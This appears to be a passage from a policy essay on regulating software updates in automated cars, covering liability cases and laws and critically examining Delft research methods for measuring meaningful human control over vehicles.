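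Governments may also disagree about whether to rely on each other's audits. A country may accept a car that another country approved while knowing little about the manufacturer's procedures. In discussions of the update rules, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of other countries' certificates for management systems, according to meeting records from GlobalAutoRegs. Industry representatives described situations in which automatic recognition would help them. Without it, companies must go through similar audits repeatedly, but a second authority could notice what the first one missed.

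In the draft rules for what UN negotiators call Phase 2, the European Commission proposes to explicitly link monitoring findings to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. Operational process design has no such link. Under the proposal, certain findings would oblige the authority to reconsider whether the vehicle should keep its approval.

### Who pays for harm

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known example of a court dividing fault between a driver and the company that designed his car's automation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

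McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for, and that the company had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla had said it would appeal, so the final sum could still change.

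The verdict shows that designers can still be partly responsible when a driver has operational control, and even when the driver misuses it. McGee had his foot on a working pedal, but the jury held Tesla partly responsible because of a defective design and inadequate warnings. This is only one case, and Californian juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023.

The verdict gave designers slow and imprecise feedback. It came more than six years after the crash, by which time Tesla had changed its software many times. Tesla's engineers also couldn't learn from the percentages whether to restrict Autopilot to motorways, rename it or improve its driver monitoring. A large award gives a company a reason to make such changes, but the company still has to decide which ones to make.

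In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers pay more of the compensation for harm. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer that still controls a car's software after sale is liable for defects that updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the car safe.

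The directive also lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, since manufacturers hold most of it. If a company refuses, the court can presume a defect. It can also do so if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. A claimant who cannot explain what went wrong inside a neural network may therefore still win.

If a case like *Benavides* came under the directive, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation, because a driver's share of the fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes to a third person. Tesla would then have to recover the driver's share from him, if he could pay. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much smaller sums for injury and death than American courts.

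Cars sold before the deadline mostly stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A large enough update might bring such a car under the new rules, because the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one from the time of the change. Extending a feature from motorways to city streets could well qualify, but courts have not yet decided how large an update has to be.

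Under a 2018 British law, the insurer compensates the victims of a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims therefore do not have to wait for experts to agree on what the software did. The insurer can limit what it pays an owner who failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. This gives owners a reason to install updates, but it also relies on them to tell critical updates from ordinary ones.

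In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for most harm the vehicle causes, whether a person or the automated system was driving, and must also insure the technical supervisor. The keeper can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if the software was defective.

Insurance can compensate victims even when nobody was culpable. It does not close the other responsibility gaps, because paying a claim does not give the victim's family an explanation or correct any fault in the car. However, an insurer that expects to recover its money from manufacturers has a reason to investigate.

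### What the Delft researchers propose

Calvert, Johnsen and George end their 2024 chapter by advising governments to consider making processes for meaningful human control mandatory for any new development, and to hold each manufacturer to an enforceable action plan. Before releasing the city-streets update, the manufacturer would have to say who is supposed to respond when the car fails to detect a cyclist, whether that person knows this is their job, and whether they can do it in time. It would also have to commit to what it would do if those answers turned out to be wrong.

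Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, add more specific ideas from a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The participants thought driving tests were out of date and that a single test could not cover a car that keeps changing. They proposed assessing drivers continuously, through regular check-ins or evaluations that change as new software arrives. Drivers might take short modules, as professionals do to keep their qualifications, or practise in simulators, as pilots do.

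Participants suggested certifying the vehicle continuously as well, with a "real-time" system that assesses software updates along with the hardware to make sure that changes do not reduce safety and that people can still control the car. They also proposed learning communities where governments, manufacturers and researchers share knowledge about one use, such as trucking or public transport. A community for a single bus route could include all the relevant parties, but one for all automated driving would probably be too broad to settle anything.

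Calvert and Zgonnikov conclude that governments can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately. An approval authority tests the car and a licensing agency tests the driver, often decades apart. Regulation 171 acknowledges that drivers need to understand what the system can do, but that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads and understands the manufacturer's material. Nobody is therefore responsible for checking whether a particular driver can supervise the current version of the car's software.

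The Dutch quiz for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) partly fills that gap. The proposals would also assess drivers when a system changes after its introduction, and would assess skill as well as knowledge. However, there is little evidence for them. Eleven invited experts at one workshop broadly agreed, but they did not rank their proposals, and nobody has tested whether continuous assessment reduces crashes. The experts may also have been more sympathetic to the idea than a random group, since the workshop began with a presentation on meaningful human control.

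Part of the 2024 chapter's proposal is already becoming law. Regulation 185 requires a safety management system and a safety case, which resemble an enforceable action plan because the manufacturer has to explain how it will keep its system safe and then show that it is doing so. But it does not cover driver assistance, where human control most depends on an inattentive person. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance and requires audits and driver monitoring, but it does not require evidence that ordinary owners can still supervise the car after six months.

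### The case against new duties

A manufacturer could reasonably object that it cannot comply with a duty to ensure meaningful human control unless someone defines that control. Philosophers still disagree about which human reasons a vehicle should track. An approval officer in one country might demand a camera that follows the driver's eyes, while one in another country accepts a paragraph in the manual. The workshop participants complained that existing policies are vague and that regulators interpret them differently, and another broad duty could make this worse.

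Courts can apply a vague standard when they have a familiar comparison. They have applied "reasonable care" for generations, and although "competent and careful human driver" will also need interpretation, most judges know what careful driving looks like. Few people have a clear picture of a vehicle under meaningful human control. Governments would do better to require specific things that the theory implies, such as a limit on where a system operates or proof that drivers understand a new function, and use the phrase "meaningful human control" only in the explanatory notes.

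Requiring regulators to approve updates could also delay repairs. Waymo was receiving about seven citations a month for its school bus fault, each involving a bus with children getting on or off, so waiting an extra month for a regulator would have meant about seven more. Security patches are even more urgent, because attackers can exploit a weakness as soon as they learn of it.

The law could treat repairs and expansions differently. A manufacturer could restrict a feature or correct a known fault at once and send the evidence afterwards, but would need approval before adding a function or widening the conditions in which the car drives. This rule would have required approval for Passenger Play and the city-streets update without delaying the school bus repair.

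Prior approval would not have covered the release that caused the school bus fault, because that release looked like routine maintenance. A repair can also cause new harm. Prior approval would catch only the changes that a manufacturer knows are important, so governments would still need fast monitoring for the rest.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a method that might help with learned software. Makers of medical devices that use AI can submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and the tests each change must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A carmaker could likewise agree with its regulator on how it will retrain its software, which tests a new version must pass and what results would make it withdraw the version. It could then release a repair within days, and the regulator would have settled the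 standard before anyone had a reason to dispute a particular result.

Regulators would need to understand the plan. The most serious objection is that a government that approves software it cannot evaluate may give the public false confidence and the manufacturer a useful defence. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX without knowing enough about MCAS, its flight-control software, and car regulators face systems that are harder to inspect than MCAS. At the Sydney meeting, Japan asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end driving software needs requirements of its own, because outsiders have trouble seeing how it reaches decisions, reproducing its errors or finding the cause of a crash.

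A government's lack of expertise is a reason to hire engineers and share their work with other countries, but it also limits what the government should promise in the meantime. An agency that cannot judge a neural network can still check which software version a car is running, how often its drivers ignore warnings and whether the crash rate rose after a release. These checks mainly require data, much of which manufacturers hold. Manufacturers can legitimately keep some information secret, such as the design of their models, but they have little legitimate reason to withhold how often their cars ran red lights.

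Secrecy also affects how much one country can rely on another's approvals. The Dutch authority may have done excellent work on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but its assessment is confidential, so drivers and cyclists in the five EU countries that accepted its approval have no way of knowing whether it did.

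## Measuring whether a vehicle is under human control

To require meaningful human control, a government would need to be able to tell whether a car has it and whether a new software version strengthens or weakens it. Braking distance can be measured in metres, but there is no unit for how well a car follows human reasons or how well a driver understands her responsibility. Researchers at Delft have tried to measure control with a scoring table, a set of equations and a driving experiment.

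### The evaluation cascade

The scoring table, which dates from 2019, covers only tracing, the requirement that somebody understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That year, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues in the Delft group divided the vehicle and its driver into core components so that manufacturers and licensing authorities could trace the chain of control through them (*A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, 2019).

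Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the table, which they call an evaluation cascade. Assessors score each person who might control the vehicle from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

| Aspect | What the assessors judge |
|---|---|
| A. Operational control | How far anyone is operating the vehicle |
| B. Human involvement | How far a person takes part |
| C. Understanding | How well that person can understand and use the system |
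| D. Moral responsibility | How well that person understands their moral responsibility for it |

For each aspect, the assessors keep only the highest score that anyone achieves. They then work down the table, carrying forward the lower of each new score and the one from the step before. The number they reach at D is the final score for tracing.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report scores for a dual-mode car, which either a person or software can drive. The car scored 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for responsibility, so its final score was 2 out of 5. Establishing who was operating the car was fairly easy. The low scores came from doubts about whether anyone understood how the system would behave in practice, or saw themselves as morally responsible for it.

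Each step keeps the lower number, so the final score is the lowest of the four, whatever their order. This strictness is sensible, because good steering cannot make up for a driver who has no idea what the software does. But the scores are judgements, and assessors may score the same case differently. Comparing two software versions would require the same assessors, working from a written description of each point on the scale.

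### An update that leaves the score unchanged

In a hypothetical assessment of the car whose manufacturer extends its motorway assistance to city streets, the assessors consider two people, the driver and an engineer who worked on the update. All the scores are invented.

| Aspect | Driver before | Engineer before | Carried down | Driver after | Engineer after | Carried down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
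| A. Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C. Understanding | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D. Moral responsibility | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Before the update, the driver knows the car's limits on motorways and knows that she is responsible for the car. Afterwards, she doesn't know that it can miss a cyclist at a junction, so her score for understanding falls from 4 to 1. The engineer does know this and scores 4, which replaces her 1, so the final score is 4 both before and after the update.

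The cascade has therefore missed the gap that the tracing condition is meant to expose, in which the driver accepts responsibility for a system she doesn't understand while the engineer who understands it feels little responsibility for it.

The mistake comes from taking the best score for each aspect separately, which lets one person's knowledge combine with another's sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and colleagues themselves write that tracing needs at least one agent with both "sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness". To check for such a person, assessors should take the lower of C and D for each individual first, and only then look for the best individual:

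Cascade = lowest of (best A, best B, best C, best D)

Person by person = lowest of (best A, best B, best individual's lower score on C and D)

Under the second rule, the driver scores 4 before the update and 1 after it, while the engineer scores 2 both times, so the car's score falls from 4 to 2. The second rule can never give a higher score than the first, and when it gives a lower one, understanding and responsibility belong to different people.

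In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), from the same research group, had judged tracing person by person. They examined the Williston crash, the Uber crash in Arizona and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in May 2018. They argued that drivers should know they may be held responsible, but cannot be expected to supervise well enough. Designers know their systems' limits, but many companies have used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame. Neither group met both parts of the tracing condition, so they concluded that there was a gap in control. In the cascade, the designers' knowledge and the drivers' awareness of responsibility could each earn a high score, and the scores would not show the gap.

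In the Uber crash, the software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact but determined that the car needed to brake only 1.3 seconds before. Emergency braking was disabled, and Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator. Even if someone at Uber understood this arrangement, they could not help the operator, who was distracted at the time.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify the highest-score rule by saying that if one person performs perfectly on an aspect, control may already be guaranteed. The rule is reasonable for braking, because one foot on the pedal is enough, but it works for knowledge only if the knowledge reaches the person who has to use it. A company might reply that no individual understands all of a modern car's software, so tracing has to allow for teams. Assessors could score a team as one person if its members really share what they know, but an engineer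 and a customer don't share knowledge that way.

Even the person-by-person rule gives driver assistance too high a score. The remaining score of 2 belongs to the engineer, who cannot steer around the cyclist. If a car relies on its driver to intervene within seconds, assessors should report the driver's own score, which is 1.

### Equations for overtaking a cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, wrote meaningful human control (MHC) as a sum:

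MHC = Tracking + Tracing

The test used a simulated Level 4 car on a two-way city street, behind a cyclist who wobbled from side to side. The car had to choose when to overtake and could not abandon the manoeuvre once it started. It met the cyclist 200 times, with up to a minute for each attempt.

Tracking is the sum of two scores for how well the car serves human reasons. The safety score depends on the car's speed and its distance from the cyclist and the centre line. The journey-time score falls the longer the car waits. Tracing is a product:

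Tracing = Knowledge × Capacity

Knowledge starts at 0.4 and approaches 1 as encounters accumulate. With the published settings, capacity equals 1 minus the share of "bad experiences", in which the cyclist moves into the path of the overtaking car. If one pass in ten goes badly, capacity is 0.9. The car overtakes once this condition holds:

2 × Knowledge × Capacity × Safety > Journey time

Waiting lowers the right-hand side, so the car becomes more likely to go. Experience raises the left-hand side, so a car with more of it will go at a lower safety score. However, each bad experience adds a centimetre to a correction that keeps the car farther from the cyclist. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer and the MHC value rose.

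Calvert and Mecacci offer the case as a demonstration and acknowledge that many of their choices are arbitrary, but some would matter a great deal if a regulator adopted them. They add the scores for tracking and tracing, which lets one make up for the other, so a car could score well with no tracing even though the theory requires both. Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because each is irrelevant without the other. The same reasoning supports multiplying tracking by tracing, or taking the lower of the two.

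The tracing term also leaves out most of what tracing means. To simplify the case, Calvert and Mecacci assume that drivers or designers are aware of their role, and so drop moral awareness from the equation. The term then mostly reflects the car's record of passing cyclists, which can improve over 200 encounters even if no person learns anything.

A more basic problem is that the safety score is always zero. The formula divides two distances by the car's speed, adds the logarithms of the results, and turns any negative result into zero. The distances are at most 1.2 metres, and the car must exceed the cyclist's 4 metres a second to get past, so both logarithms are negative. A car that followed the printed equations with the published settings would never overtake. The simulated car did, so the program presumably included some scaling that the article omits.

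Calvert and Mecacci's most useful idea for software updates is to ask whether some element of control has increased or decreased since an earlier time. This idea doesn't depend on the equations. They argue that it makes more sense than trying to show that meaningful human control is 100% present, which no scale could do because people's values and reasons nearly always conflict to some extent. A regulator could compare two versions of a car's software this way without first settling how much control is enough.

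### Four properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that developers of AI systems can work towards. Each suggests a question about the city-streets update:

| Property | Question about the update |
|---|---|
| People have clearly defined a moral operational design domain, and mechanisms keep the system inside it | On which streets do people accept that the software may drive? |
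| Humans and the system have compatible representations of each other, their surroundings and that domain | Does the driver know which junctions the car cannot handle? |
| Humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | Can she override the steering in time? |
| The system's actions link to at least one human who is aware of their responsibility | Who will answer for a missed cyclist, and do they know it? |

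The moral operational design domain adds moral and social limits to the ordinary one. A car's sensors may work well outside a primary school at pick-up time, but parents and the council may want a person to drive there. A manufacturer can widen the ordinary domain overnight, before anyone has discussed the moral limits.

These properties are easier to investigate than tracking and tracing, because each gives an engineer something to check. But ability and responsibility are still separate properties, so an assessor would again have to make sure that the same person has both.

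### Silent failures in a simulator

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, Ashwin George, Lucas Suryana and colleagues tested how drivers' behaviour relates to their sense of control and responsibility. They wrote questions about the last three properties and left out the moral domain because it was the same throughout the experiment.

The 24 drivers were students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with a motor that could push back. The car travelled 1.4 kilometres along a rural road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. The drivers could steer but had no pedals.

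Each driver made one run without automation, then four with shared steering and four with traded steering. In shared steering, the driver and the software both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the car follows the combined result. In traded steering, only one of them has control at a time. The driver takes over by pushing the wheel with more than a slight force, and the software gradually takes control back once she has relaxed for a second.

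In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected it, gave no warning, and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had not intervened. George and colleagues had told the drivers that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

They predicted eight differences between the two kinds of steering and found four of them. In the table, β is the value for traded steering minus the value for shared steering, in standard deviations.

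| Measure | With shared steering | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | −1.37 | < 0.001 |

There was no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed the steering, how far it strayed from its planned path, or how much drivers and software pushed against each other.

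The largest differences are the hardest to interpret. George and colleagues timed each reaction from the moment the software began to steer towards the motorcycle. In shared steering, they stopped timing when the driver and the software began to push against each other, but in traded steering they stopped when the driver gained control. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. Part of shared steering's apparent advantage could therefore come from these definitions. Time to collision was defined the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence that shared steering left more room for error, although the effect is smaller.

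Shared steering probably helps because the driver never stops steering. That fits the earlier finding that experience helped drivers when they used cruise control alone but not when the car also steered. A manufacturer could therefore strengthen or weaken the driver's control with an update that changes only how the wheel feels.

### Feeling in control

After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, but the data confirmed only one. The more a driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (β = −0.34, p = 0.001).

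A second link was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). With 15 tests, about half of such experiments would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance if the tests were independent and there were no real links. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. The link between conflict and feeling understood meets that threshold, but the link between reaction time and feeling in control doesn't, so another study needs to replicate it.

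George and colleagues considered whether drivers who felt in control had become complacent and reacted late. They thought this unlikely because shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their statistical model accounts for the difference between the two kinds of steering, so the link between feeling in control and reacting late concerns differences within each kind. Among drivers using the same steering, those who felt more in control could still have reacted more slowly. The researchers' other explanation is that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control.

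A high rating doesn't show that a driver can prevent a crash. If a manufacturer used such ratings to approve an update, it might choose a version that made people feel more capable while they reacted more slowly.

It is just as easy to mistake the feeling of being understood for actual understanding. The car's software in this experiment followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, yet some people felt understood when the wheel resisted them less. George and colleagues point out that designers may be able to create this feeling by tuning the steering. Reducing the wheel's resistance could then raise a car's rating without making the car respond to any additional human reason.

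Drivers felt fairly responsible with both shared and traded steering, even though the software kept steering them towards motorcycles. This seems to be because the researchers had told them they were responsible. One driver wrote of feeling less responsible when shared steering seemed to force a move, and another when traded steering left them with nothing to do.

The experiment was small, and its drivers were young and mostly from one university. They also experienced a failure in every automated run, roughly once every 100 seconds. An owner who has driven for months without a failure would probably react more slowly. The researchers used simple versions of both kinds of steering, without the takeover warnings a real car might give. They acknowledge most of these limits and treat the results as preliminary evidence for a method of testing.

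That method could be useful to other researchers, who would start from a situation in which the driver's goals might differ from the automation's, identify the relevant properties, and choose both questions and behavioural measures before the experiment. George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could include the results in safety cases, and that regulators could request a design change or more driver training where control is weak.

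### Building human reasons into driving decisions

Tracking is easier to test if engineers can see which reasons the software took into account. For his 2026 doctoral thesis, Suryana interviewed automated-vehicle experts about everyday situations with no obviously right answer. Their reasons came in several layers, often applied at the same time, and changed with the context. He concluded that a fixed list of values or separate penalties would not represent these reasons well.

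His solution is to put human reasons into a form software can process and add a supervisory layer beside the car's existing planner. The planner still generates paths and the controller still steers. The new layer evaluates how well each path serves people's reasons and can adjust the car's behaviour, so a manufacturer would not have to design a new controller.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, describe one way to do the judging. For each possible path, the software scores how well it serves each person's reasons, combines the scores, and uses a balance function to discourage paths that neglect anyone. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The scores below are invented, out of 10, and the balance function simply adds the lowest score to the average:

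| Path | Lawmaker | Cyclist | Passenger | Average | Average plus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Cross the line and leave a wide gap | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 9 | 1 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

Waiting does better on the average, while crossing the line does better on the balanced score. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample algorithm would keep the car behind the cyclist, because the traffic rule is more distal than the passenger's wish. Scoring allows a sensible compromise, but it also lets a passenger's impatience be weighed against the law. Somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets, and a small change in those weights could reverse the result.

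Because the scoring layer lists its reasons explicitly, an engineer or inspector can find and question a change, such as a new version giving the passenger more weight. But the layer cannot help a cyclist whom the cameras have missed, so Suryana argues in his propositions that tracking must run from perception and prediction through to control.

### A before-and-after test for each version

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* describes Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop on regulation, which proposed certifying vehicles continuously as their software changes. Suryana concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. For example, a driver who swerves in time may have understood the car's limits or may just have happened to look up. A test of human control for each software version would therefore have to measure the car and the people responsible for it separately.

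Testers could run the old and new versions of the car through the same scenes, changing one relevant fact at a time. They might move a lane closure half a kilometre, or have a pedestrian push a bicycle. They can do much of this with existing methods for comparing software versions. The testers would have to agree beforehand which human reasons the car should follow, or they could end up choosing whichever reasons suited the new version.

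The testers would list everyone the design relies on and what each person has to do. They would then check each person's knowledge, ability to act in time and awareness of responsibility, without substituting one person's score for another's. For driver assistance, they would test ordinary owners who are used to the old version. They could ask these owners what the new version does at a junction, then put them in a simulator in which it fails without warning. The testers should give more weight to whether the owners avoid a collision than to whether they feel in control.

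Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one at Delft. Suppose 90% of drivers prevent a particular collision with the old version and only 80% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 200 drivers for each version. Letting the same drivers try both versions would reduce the number, but only a driver's first failure is a real surprise, because after that she expects another.

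No company could run the full experiment every six weeks. It would be reasonable to require it only when an update changes steering, braking, warnings or the conditions in which the system works, and to rely on fleet data for other releases. Fleet data could show, for example, whether drivers had begun to respond later to warnings, but not how they would respond to a silent failure that hasn't happened yet.

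The testers would also need to decide in advance how large a decline should stop a release, and they should not let better performance by the car offset worse performance by the driver. An update that halves the number of missed cyclists may well be worth releasing even if drivers understand it less well, but the manufacturer should then have to limit or explain the new function instead of reporting a better average.

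If testers compared each version only with the one before it, small losses could add up. If the rule allowed a fall of two percentage points per release, ten releases could reduce the share of drivers who prevent the collision from 90% to 70%, and every release would pass. The testers should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one. They would also need to repeat the driver test after a few months of use, because drivers' attention in the field studies declined within weeks while the software stayed the same.
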